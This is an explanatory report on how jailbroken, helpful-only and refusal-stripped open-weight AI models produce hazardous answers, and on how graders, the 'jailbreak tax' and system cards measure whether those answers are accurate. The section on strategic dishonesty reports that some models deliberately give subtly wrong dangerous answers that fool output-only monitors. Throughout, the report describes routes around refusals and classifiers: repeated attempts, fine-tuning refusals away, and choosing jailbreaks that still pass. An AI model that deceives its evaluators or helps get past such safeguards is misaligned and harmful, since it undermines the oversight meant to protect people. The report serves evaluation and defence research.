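# Documented cases of accurate, actionable hazardous output from jailbroken and helpful-only AI models

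## What makes a hazardous answer usable, and which models give them

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to answer almost any request. The text includes virology, toxicology and computer security, so a capable model has learned much that could help someone do serious harm. Developers therefore add safeguards, meaning anything that stops a model from giving dangerous help, but these sometimes fail, and some people remove them on purpose. Researchers, journalists and developers have published cases in which a model then described how to make a weapon or wrote an exploit, code that uses a software flaw to do something the software should not allow.

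The published cases are hard to compare. Some answers were accurate enough to alarm specialists, while others contained mistakes that would have ruined any attempt to use them. Some studies also report a jailbreak tax, the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when someone tricks it into answering. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI writing about their own products.

### How a model comes to answer

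OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the company's GPT-6 Astra model, lists the usual layers of protection. OpenAI trains the model to refuse and adds safety classifiers, which are separate models that read inputs or outputs and block dangerous ones. The company also looks for abuse after the fact and acts against it, and it applies stricter refusals to accounts it judges to be higher risk.

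A classifier has to allow some dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful ends, and block others. For example, a scientist making a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then retrained the classifier in August 2026 and cut biology blocks by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design are still blocked. When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so the user may still get an answer. Someone who reports that "Claude answered" may therefore be describing Opus 5's answer.

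There are three main ways around all this, and they put different models in front of different people.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safeguarded model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. Anyone with an account can try one. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its published report on the model's safety tests, accounts for this with multi-turn tests that the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. OpenAI runs these tests on the model alone. In the public product, a jailbreak that beats the refusal training must also get past the classifiers.

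A helpful-only model is a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. Developers use it for testing because refusals hide what the model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that several of its biology results came from a helpful-only version for this reason, though even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks. Developers never release these models to the public, but they give access to staff and to some outside testers and governments. According to NIST, the US standards institute, developers frequently give its AI testing centre, CAISI, models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

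Some customers get access to capabilities that are restricted in public models. Mythos 5.1 has the same parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the public Fable 5.1, but looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic limits direct access to vetted people and organisations. OpenAI likewise opened Astra's full cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the group includes the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure.

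The last route is the open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Anyone who has the parameters can train the refusals away, and no classifier or account monitoring covers a model running on a private computer. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their refusals removed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had repackaged them into 8,164 compressed copies that run on consumer hardware, so deleting an original no longer removes the model from circulation. Toward the end of the period, the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. These figures count repositories rather than distinct models, and a language model did the sorting, so the exact totals deserve some caution, but the overall scale is clear.

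The most accessible models tend to be less capable. About 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs found hold models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a laptop but much less capable than the strongest systems. Classifiers guard the strongest systems, and only the developer and its chosen testers can use the helpful-only versions. A hazardous transcript from a helpful-only model is therefore good evidence of what the model can do, but much weaker evidence of what a stranger could get from the product.

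### Five tests of an answer

Suppose someone asks a model how to make Stilton, a blue cheese that is easy to get wrong. Five tests apply to the reply, and it can pass some and fail others.

A response counts as *answered* only if it gives instructions. A refusal doesn't count, and neither does a history of Stilton that leaves out how to make the cheese.

A usable answer must be *correct*. Suppose a reply about making blue cheese tells the reader to press the curd under a heavy weight, as one would for Cheddar. This is a mistake, because blue mould grows in the gaps of a loose, unpressed curd and the weight closes them. But the advice sounds like good practice, and a reader couldn't detect the mistake from the tone of the reply.

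*Complete.* Another reply gets every step it lists right but leaves out the piercing. Makers pierce the cheese with needles after some weeks of ripening to let air reach the mould. Without that step the cheese stays white inside, even though the reply contains no false statements.

A hazardous answer is usable only if the person who has it can carry it out. For comparison, a full and accurate cheese recipe may tell the reader to cut the curd once it "breaks cleanly". A dairy worker knows what that looks like, but a beginner doesn't and cuts too early. The beginner lacks tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions often leave out. The beginner also lacks a cool, damp room to ripen the cheese in.

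A hazardous answer should also be judged by how much it adds to what was already available. If a book in the local library gives the same instructions, even a perfect answer only saves the reader a trip there.

An answer is actionable if it is correct and complete enough for someone to carry it out. This definition does not cover who could carry it out or whether they needed the model to do so.

The tests also don't quite form a sequence, because an answer can fail one and still help some users. A cheesemaker whose last six batches of blue cheese stayed white might ask what went wrong and get back one sentence about piercing the cheese with needles. That sentence is far from a complete recipe, but it may be the only thing this cheesemaker was missing. An expert can also use an answer that contains errors, because they can spot the bad advice about the heavy weight and ignore it, though an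 expert needs the answer least. Anthropic saw this pattern when specialists tried to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while those who didn't know how carried the errors into their plans.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Five kinds of evidence turn up again and again in this field, and none of them covers all five tests.

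| Evidence | Tests it can settle | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with an answer key | Correct | Usually asks for single facts or fixes, seldom for a whole procedure |
| Expert reading of the output | Correct and complete, in the expert's judgement | Nobody carries the plan out, and experts disagree |
| Running the code | Correct and complete | Works for software only |
| Controlled trial with people | Usable, adds | Slow and costly, and uses harmless stand-in tasks |
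| Records of real misuse | Answered, sometimes usable | Misses undetected cases and has no comparison group |

The trials in the fourth row measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have.

A benchmark run on a safeguarded model measures both what the model knows and whether it will answer, although benchmarks look like the cleanest of the five kinds of evidence. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in the making of biological threats. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused or sidestepped many of the questions. When OpenAI counted those as successes, the score rose to 90%. The company's threshold for concern, taken from the experts' most common answers, is 80%, so whether Astra crossed it depends on how refusals and evasions are counted. If they all scored zero in the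 first count, Astra was right on about 86% of the questions it did answer, though it might not have done as well on the rest. OpenAI took the cautious reading and treated the model as dangerous in this domain.

A second difficulty is that a test measures only the abilities that testers manage to draw out. OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound because better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more. Tests can also overstate a model's ability, since it may do well on the questions but badly on the job they stand for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

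Expert review comes closer to assessing the whole task, and it works best when the experts score each test separately. Anthropic asked its specialists to score the feasibility and uplift of each attack scenario they had developed with Mythos 5.1. The feasibility scale runs from 0, for plans with fundamental errors, to 3, for plans that a motivated expert could execute without significant changes, which is roughly what "actionable" means. The uplift scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few living experts could provide. The experts rated the scenarios as largely feasible, but the biologists' median uplift score was 2, for help that saves an expert time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists placed the model near a knowledgeable specialist on uplift, while a third gave it 0. These scores are expert opinions about uplift,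 and measuring it requires a trial with a comparison group.

### Why the public record is partial

Outsiders can check little of this evidence because the most telling transcripts are also the most dangerous to print, and confidentiality agreements hide other details. Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, shared several chatbot conversations with the New York Times but withheld others he thought too dangerous to pass on. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* says that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot before release, described an alarming session to the same newspaper but would not name the chatbot, citing a confidentiality agreement. Readers therefore can't tell which model alarmed him or whether the public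 version would have done the same.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside testers' access also depends on the developer's discretion and rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that two outside groups had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for such models suggests at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with less than a week or so find the obvious problems but cannot build new tests or repeat failed ones. They also accept that developers have good reason to redact transcripts that name specific pathogens, or to share them only under non-disclosure agreements.

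System cards vary a great deal in what they disclose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological ability, drawn up with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It lists what a reader needs to judge a result, including how many questions there were, who graded them, which safeguards were on, and how human experts did. The item about safeguards matters because a developer that tests only the safeguarded version can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak.

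In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one card, and only eight were met in full. No single test in the Gemini card met more than five of the criteria that applied to it, even partly, and no test in the Claude card met more than 11.

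All three cards failed to meet the same seven criteria, three of which stand out. No card printed an example question, so readers could not tell whether a high score meant recalling facts or planning a procedure. Anthropic, for instance, reported results on a private set of 33 bioweapons questions without showing any of them. No card fully described its elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and number of attempts testers used to get the model's best work, so a low score might reflect the testers' lack of effort rather than the model's limits. No card stated concretely what results would have changed the developer's conclusion about the model's capabilities.

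Smaller omissions also affected how capable the models appeared. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although one of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test. OpenAI used an easy format of a virology test, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

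Some of the gaps have innocent explanations. Developers may worry about helping attackers, revealing commercial methods, or letting test questions leak into the training data of later models. Reed and colleagues suggest printing one redacted example and showing the rest to an independent body that publicly vouches for it. Their comparison has limits. All three authors helped write the standard they applied, the scoring required judgement, and they looked only at benchmarks, leaving out expert red-teaming and uplift trials. They also chose companies that were already among the most open.

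Reporting has improved since then at the top of the industry. In their 2026 cards, OpenAI gives scores with and without refusals, and Anthropic prints the experts' scoring rubric. Outside the top companies, developers publish far less. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers on risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. Those last four all release open-weight models, so the models that people can most easily run without safeguards are largely the ones whose makers have tested them least. Alibaba's Qwen family alone accounts for roughly three in ten of the stripped-down repositories that 10a Labs counted.

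## Telling a correct answer from a plausible one

Most research on jailbreaks reports an attack success rate, the share of dangerous requests for which a grader marks the model's answer as a success. The grader is usually a program, since few research teams can pay people to read thousands of answers. The simplest graders accept anything that isn't a refusal, so a fluent answer full of mistakes counts as much as a correct one.

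### How graders count successes

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests for each model, and graded the results in three ways. The simplest grader counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It gave one family of attacks a success rate of 96.0%. A second grader, a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was, gave the same family 2.7%. The researchers also read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 just restated the request.

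The third grader, a trained classifier, gave that family a success rate of 62.7%. The order of the three graders from lenient to strict varies by attack. On a different attack, the classifier counted no attempts as successes, while the language model counted 37.3%. A reader therefore can't correct a published rate by subtracting a fixed amount.

The number of attempts matters too, because a request usually counts as a success if any attempt works. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 90 works is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%, even though the jailbreak is no better. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the number and arrangement of attempts for two attacks, the one that had led by 32 percentage points fell 50 points behind. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer,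 or which attack is stronger, rest on similarly mismatched comparisons.

### Empty answers and invented ones

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The paper that reported this rate had printed the start of an answer that looked like instructions for a bomb. The full answers that Souly and colleagues got were mostly empty or incoherent, and contained no usable information about explosives.

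The StrongREJECT paper compared several graders with human judgement. Five paid labellers rated 1,361 answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (a complete jailbreak). A grader that searched for refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on average. The paper's own grader, also called StrongREJECT, was off by about 0.01.

StrongREJECT uses a language model to decide whether an answer is a refusal and to rate how specific and convincing it is. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer scores the average of the two ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This method handles empty answers well, but neither rating measures whether an answer is correct. A recipe that says to press a Stilton under a heavy weight is wrong, because Stilton isn't pressed, but it is specific and convincing and would score well. Agreement with the human labellers doesn't show that the scores track correctness, because the labellers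 may have missed the same mistakes. Souly and colleagues also chose questions that someone with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, and checking a laboratory procedure is much harder.

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* that many reported jailbreaks are hallucinations, fluent output that is false or beside the point. Some of these answers run counter to the request, drift off topic or contradict themselves, which a careful reader can spot without knowing the field. False facts are harder to catch, so their grader runs any code in a closed test environment and compares chemical and biological answers with expert-written reference answers. Where no reference exists, the grader relies on a language model's stored knowledge, which may contain the same mistake.

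### Answers that are wrong on purpose

Some of the false answers may be deliberate. Developers train models to be honest, helpful and harmless, but a model can't fully meet all three aims when a request is dangerous. It can refuse, which is unhelpful. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2026) found that some leading models instead answer dishonestly, with output that sounds dangerous but contains subtle errors or wouldn't work in practice. This strategic dishonesty varied unpredictably, even within one family of models, and the paper found no clear cause. More capable models were better at it.

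These answers fooled every output-only monitor that Panfilov and colleagues tested. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally, did detect them. The team validated the probes on tasks with verifiable answers. But probes require access to the model's internals, so someone who has only a transcript can't use them.

A convincing but useless answer helps defenders because the attacker may waste weeks on it. In *Training with Honeypots*, Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 5,000 useless answers that most current graders flag as harmful, and trained three models to lean towards such answers if their safeguards failed. In one example, a chatbot explains how to write hate mail and recommends invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. Four automatic graders, including StrongREJECT, called the answer harmful, but human readers did not. If developers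 adopt this kind of training, attack success rates will become an even less reliable measure of harm.

### Checking a procedure step by step

A grader can check factual claims one at a time, but a procedure can fail even when every sentence in it is true. For example, software instructions fail if they tell the user to run a command before installing the package it needs. A procedure can also fail because it omits a step, such as piercing a Stilton so that air reaches the mold inside. Longer procedures have more chances to go wrong. If each step of a ten-step procedure has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole procedure has only about a 60% chance of being right.

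*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) introduces a grader called SEAV to tell correct answers from plausible ones. SEAV checks whether an answer is relevant to the harmful request, factually correct, workable in the order its steps are given, and complete enough to be of use. Together, these four criteria come close to the meaning of "actionable".

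SEAV has four stages, and a language model does the judging in each:

1. It splits the answer into steps, keeping the original wording.
2. It searches the web for evidence on each step, then marks the step as correct and relevant, correct but irrelevant, or unverified.
3. It shuffles the steps so that the model can't rely on the order given, works out which steps must come before which, and compares the result with the original order.
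4. It weighs all of this and gives the answer a score from 0 to 1.

A score of 0.25 means that nobody could reliably follow the procedure, and 0.5 means that it gives partial guidance with significant gaps. SEAV counts any procedure that scores above 0.25 as a success, even if it has significant gaps.

To test the third stage, Wu and colleagues took 137 procedures from the how-to site wikiHow and rearranged the steps so that at least one came too early. StrongREJECT changed its verdict on 1.5% of the procedures it had accepted in their original order, and SEAV on 61.0%. An ordinary language-model judge with web search did so on 81.7%, but it had accepted fewer than half of the originals, and it was also more likely than SEAV to change its verdict when the new order was still valid. When SEAV used a different judging model, GLM-5, it caught only about 37% of the faulty procedures.

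The test of false content used 154 answers from the strategic dishonesty research, each to a different harmful request. In every case, a model had been offered several replies and picked the one with deliberate errors. Five existing graders accepted between 57% and 96% of these answers, and StrongREJECT accepted the most. SEAV accepted 65 of them (42%).

SEAV's improvement probably comes more from checking each step separately, and from a scoring rule that treats a step without supporting evidence as false, than from web search. Giving web search to an ordinary language-model judge only moved its acceptance rate from 57.8% to 57.1%. A grader could also do well on this test by rejecting more answers of every kind, so Wu and colleagues ran SEAV on 262 answers that a person had labelled as clear successes or clear failures. It accepted 97.4% of the successes, which suggests that it isn't just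 stricter.

The 42% figure is uncertain. Nobody checked the 154 answers individually, and the researchers inferred that they were false from the option the model had picked. If some were accidentally correct, SEAV was right to accept them. Very few of the requests concerned violence, so the set gives little information about weapons. The figure also depends heavily on the judge. With GLM-5 instead of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, SEAV accepted 18% of the false answers, and about 30% in a separate set of GLM-5 runs.

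SEAV doesn't filter its web sources for reliability either. Three people reviewed SEAV's final scores for 63 answers, and a majority agreed with 62 of them. But they compared each score with the evidence SEAV had gathered, so they could check only whether the score followed from that evidence, not whether the evidence was correct.

### What remains of 100 reported successes

Wu and colleagues also ran SEAV on answers that four public benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks, using only those with ordered steps.

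| Benchmark | Reported successes rechecked | Still valid under SEAV | Left of every 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 77 | 100 |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 53 | 78 |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 32 | 65 |
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 25 | 49 |

On three of the four, SEAV reclassified between 22% and 51% of the reported successes as invalid. The JailbreakBench result is the most surprising, because the sample contained only answers that all three human annotators had called successful. Either all three annotators mistook plausible answers for correct ones about half the time, or SEAV was too strict. Nobody has settled the disagreements case by case.

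Suppose a paper reports 100 successes that resemble the answers from those three benchmarks taken together. SEAV would reject about 35 and keep 65. If it also misses 42% of false answers, as it did with the deliberately false set, then the 35 rejections imply about 60 wrong answers in total. The other 25 would be among the 65 it kept, leaving about 40 correct answers.

That calculation assumes that SEAV never rejects a correct answer and that ordinary mistakes are as hard to spot as deliberate ones. Either assumption could be false, so the figure of 40 is not an estimate. The calculation does show that a strict grader can pass a wrong answer.

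Some of the correct answers would also be too vague to use, since SEAV mainly checks what an answer contains and is weaker at detecting what it leaves out. In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues used GLM-5 to check 553 responses from their test sets for concrete detail, such as quantities and named materials. Only about 60% of the responses it could assess had enough detail.

### When strict grading understates the risk

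A strict grader can make the opposite mistake and mark down a correct answer. SEAV's scoring rule counts a step against an answer if a web search finds no support for it. That is reasonable for ordinary how-to questions, but public sources on weapons may leave out the most important details. The rule could therefore penalise the answers that add most to what is already available. Expert reviewers can recognise a correct step without finding it on the web.

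One or two wrong steps can also sink an entire answer under SEAV, even if an expert could spot them and use the rest.

Attackers can also repeat a request. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old model from Meta, without any jailbreak. On a single attempt, it answered none of them. When they asked each one 100 times, every request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase, but some of these answers were gibberish. The language-model grader found at least one successful answer for 50% of the requests, and a researcher reading by hand found one for roughly 42%. The hand count was informal and the model is small, but a single refusal was clearly a poor guide to what the model would do over 100 attempts.

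Souly and colleagues saw something similar when they tested 37 other jailbreaks on three models. Most of the jailbreaks scored poorly, but when the researchers kept only the best answer to each question, the average score was at least 0.95 out of 1 on every model.

In both experiments, however, a grader picked the best answer, which an attacker would have to do alone. A specialist may be able to, but a novice with 100 plausible answers and no way to tell which is correct may be little better off than a novice with one. Extra attempts therefore help most when the attacker can check the results. An attacker might also combine correct pieces from several flawed answers, which SEAV did not test.

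Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a model should refuse some requests, including how to make biological or chemical weapons, whatever the quality of its answer. If the model gave a wrong answer to such a request, SEAV would record a failed jailbreak, even though the safeguard had not made the model refuse. They recommend using SEAV alongside measures of refusal, which would keep the test of whether a model refuses separate from the test of whether its answer is correct.

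A wrong answer is also weak evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. SEAV evaluates only the final text and can't distinguish a deliberate error from an honest mistake. If the error was deliberate, a different jailbreak or some retraining might bring out the correct answer. Pandey and colleagues maintain that current models usually give correct, usable content once jailbroken, which is hard to reconcile with the more drastic reclassifications in Wu's study. Researchers can test a jailbreak's effect on accuracy more directly with harmless questions that have known answers.

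## How much ability a jailbroken model loses

A jailbreak changes the prompt, which can make the model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model with no training to refuse. Dolphin would have answered anyway, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreaks. The jailbreaks that were best at getting answers out of safeguarded models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The researchers graded those answers with StrongREJECT, which doesn't check correctness. But jailbreaks also made OpenAI's GPT-4o do worse on harmless exam questions, which have an answer key.

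### Measuring the loss

The formula for the jailbreak tax is:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 80 of 100 questions right but only 60 under a jailbreak, it has lost 20 percentage points. That is a quarter of its original score, so the jailbreak tax is 25%. For a model that started at 40, the same 20-point loss would be a tax of 50%. Researchers report losses both in percentage points and as a share of the original score, and the two are easy to confuse.

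The name and the formula come from *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answers. If a jailbreak gets answers to 50 of the 100 questions and 30 of those answers are right, the jailbroken accuracy is 60% and the tax is still 25%. A jailbreak that often fails to get an answer can therefore have a low tax.

Few dangerous requests have an answer key, so Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity and 1,000 school maths problems, plus some harder competition maths. They trained some of Meta's Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions on one of these subjects and instructed others to do so. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's existing refusal training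 would apply. Odd wording alone could lower a model's score, so they compared the results with versions of the same problems about harmless subjects such as unicorns.

The worst of eight jailbreaks removed 92% of the model's accuracy on maths, while a few removed almost none. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest loss was 26%. Jailbreaks that were equally good at getting answers often reduced accuracy by very different amounts, so a high success rate was little indication that the answers were right.

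Some of the wrong answers looked careful. In a problem about two smugglers' pay, a jailbroken model showed detailed working but concluded that one earned 7 kilograms more than the other, when the correct answer was 20 kilograms.

The refusal training itself didn't cause the loss of accuracy. Accuracy returned to normal when the researchers overrode their own instruction to refuse, and the model kept most of its accuracy when they trained the refusals away. For most of the jailbreaks, the loss was similarly large at every size of Llama 3.1, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

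### More capable models lose less

A year later, a team at Anthropic got a different result on its own models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models with 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced outsiders who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points). The strongest, Opus 4.6, lost 7.7% (7.1 points) when set to maximum thinking, which lets it reason at length before it answers.

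| Question set | Haiku 4.5: normal → jailbroken | Relative loss | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking: normal → jailbroken | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2 → 55.1 | 33% | 89.9 → 87.8 | 2% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in lab protocols) | 53.7 → 37.5 | 30% | 66.7 → 66.7 | 0% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions | 47.9 → 32.7 | 32% | 71.9 → 67.4 | 6% |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6 → 39.7 | 31% | 97.0 → 73.2 | 25% |
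| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 → 39.1 | 39% | 92.4 → 87.3 | 6% |

Haiku lost about a third of its accuracy on all five question sets. Most of Opus's average loss comes from CloningScenarios, and its mean loss on the other four sets is only about 3.5%. The CloningScenarios scores are uncertain because they appear to come from only 33 questions.

Even there, a model with a high tax can still be capable, and the ability it keeps matters more for misuse than the ability it loses. Thinking for longer raised Opus 4.6's normal score on CloningScenarios from 75.8% to 97.0% and its jailbroken score from 62.7% to 73.2%. The tax went up because the normal score improved more. The jailbroken Opus still beat an older model, Sonnet 4.5, working without a jailbreak, on this set and the other four.

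Zhu and colleagues read some of the transcripts and found one reason for the difference between models. Weaker models often failed to understand the jailbroken question, so they never got as far as answering it. Stronger models usually understood it and only had to solve the problem itself. Jailbreaks that added a lot of text also tended to reduce a model's ability more.

The two studies disagree about whether more capable models lose less ability when jailbroken, but they could both be right. On biosecurity questions, the largest Llama model scored 82.8% without a jailbreak, almost the same as Haiku 4.5. The 2025 study therefore stopped at roughly the level of ability where Anthropic's began, and the loss may only start to shrink above that level. The jailbreaks were also mostly different, and Anthropic's 28 left out the ones that reduced ability most in the 2025 study. Because of these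 differences, the two headline figures, 92% and 7.7%, don't show a trend.

### Recall, reasoning and longer tasks

Jailbreaks reduced the models' recall less than their reasoning. The average performance loss across all the Claude models was 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. WMDP Bio mostly tests recall, and letting the models reason before answering raised their normal scores by only about 1 percentage point, compared with about 25 points on GPQA Diamond.

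This pattern comes from only five question sets and could have another cause, such as question length. Zhu and colleagues call it suggestive. Nikolić and colleagues found no similar pattern in maths, where jailbroken models didn't lose more accuracy on harder problems. The pattern Zhu and colleagues found would make sense, though, if a jailbreak takes up some of the attention that a model needs for a long chain of reasoning. A jailbroken model would then be more reliable when it states a fact than when it works out why an experiment failed.

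The loss was much larger when the model had to carry out a whole task. In a preliminary test, Anthropic gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 30 open-ended biology research tasks. The model worked as an agent, searching the web and handing parts of the job to copies of itself. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Across nine jailbreaks, its score fell by an average of 40% in relative terms, to about 35%. The same model lost between 8% and 15% on single questions.

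The 40% figure could easily change. The model lost less than 2% of its ability under one jailbreak and more than 75% under another. The researchers had adapted all nine jailbreaks from attacks designed for single answers, and the agent followed the adapted instructions only part of the time. The researchers expect that a more sophisticated attacker might preserve more of the model's ability. An attacker who asks only single questions and does the rest of the work alone would also avoid this loss, but would need more skill.

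### How far to trust the 7.7%

Zhu and colleagues expect other companies' models to follow the same trend, but they tested only Claude.

Most of the other problems come from using harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Panfilov and colleagues found that some leading models can deliberately give wrong answers to dangerous requests. Harmless questions, such as those about DNA cloning, wouldn't reveal this because they give a model no reason to do so. The 2025 study came a little closer to a real attack because its models at least treated the questions as forbidden.

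Multiple-choice questions also hide part of the loss. On WMDP Bio, which has four options per question, a model that knew nothing could still get 25% by guessing. If we count only the accuracy above 25%, Haiku's loss rises from 33% to 47%, and Opus's from about 2% to 3%. When someone asks for a procedure, there is also no list of options that includes the right answer.

The scores are also based on the assumption that an attacker phrases questions well. Zhu and colleagues put every question in ten styles, for example by asking the model to criticise its own reasoning, and kept the best score for each jailbreak. No style scored best more than about a fifth of the time, and using a single style would have lowered most of the jailbroken scores by several percentage points. An attacker without an answer key can't tell which style is working on a dangerous request but could practise on harmless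 questions first, so the assumption isn't far-fetched. Zhu and colleagues selected the normal scores in the same way, which keeps the comparison fair.

The average mainly describes attacks that would have failed, because most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer got past Anthropic's classifiers. An attacker would choose one that works. The strongest attack in the study got at least 92% of a small batch of harmful requests past the classifiers and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking by about 2%.

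This supports Anthropic's advice that developers shouldn't rely on the jailbreak tax to argue that a model is safe. One working jailbreak that leaves most of the model's ability intact is enough to defeat that argument, even if all the others ruin the answers. But the study doesn't show that the harmful answers were correct, because Anthropic measured accuracy only on the harmless questions. It used 25 harmful requests to see what the classifiers would block.

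### Models that need no jailbreak

People who use a helpful-only model, or an open-weight model with its refusals removed, can ask in plain words without a jailbreak. Any loss of ability would have to come from removing the refusals, which usually does the model little damage. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested Llama 3 models of up to 405 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that the larger models scored at least as well after their safeguards were removed as before.

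OpenAI studied the worst-case risks of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models, in August 2025, before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the model's refusals. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it did as well as before on general science questions. They then trained it further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

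In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat a version of OpenAI's o3 without refusals by one point on an internal test of tacit knowledge, but did worse on the other three internal tests. The two models scored about the same on four outside tests from SecureBio. The public version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After retraining, it did better on those questions than human experts, who scored roughly 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

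The extra training made no clear difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and its mistakes were mostly general ones, such as wasting time or giving up too early. The retrained model did no better than o3 on any test. In simulated computer networks, where a model has to chain many steps, every model scored 0% unless it got hints.

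OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded from the tests that the model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, that threshold means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result contributed to its decision to release the model. The company also argued that other open-weight models were already about as capable on most of the biology tests. It hadn't retrained those models, so it probably underestimated what they could do if someone retrained them to cause harm.

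Wallace and colleagues say a determined attacker might do better than they did, because their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and some of the scores were noisy. They also warn against comparing each new open-weight model only with the last one, since a series of small steps could still lead to a dangerous model.

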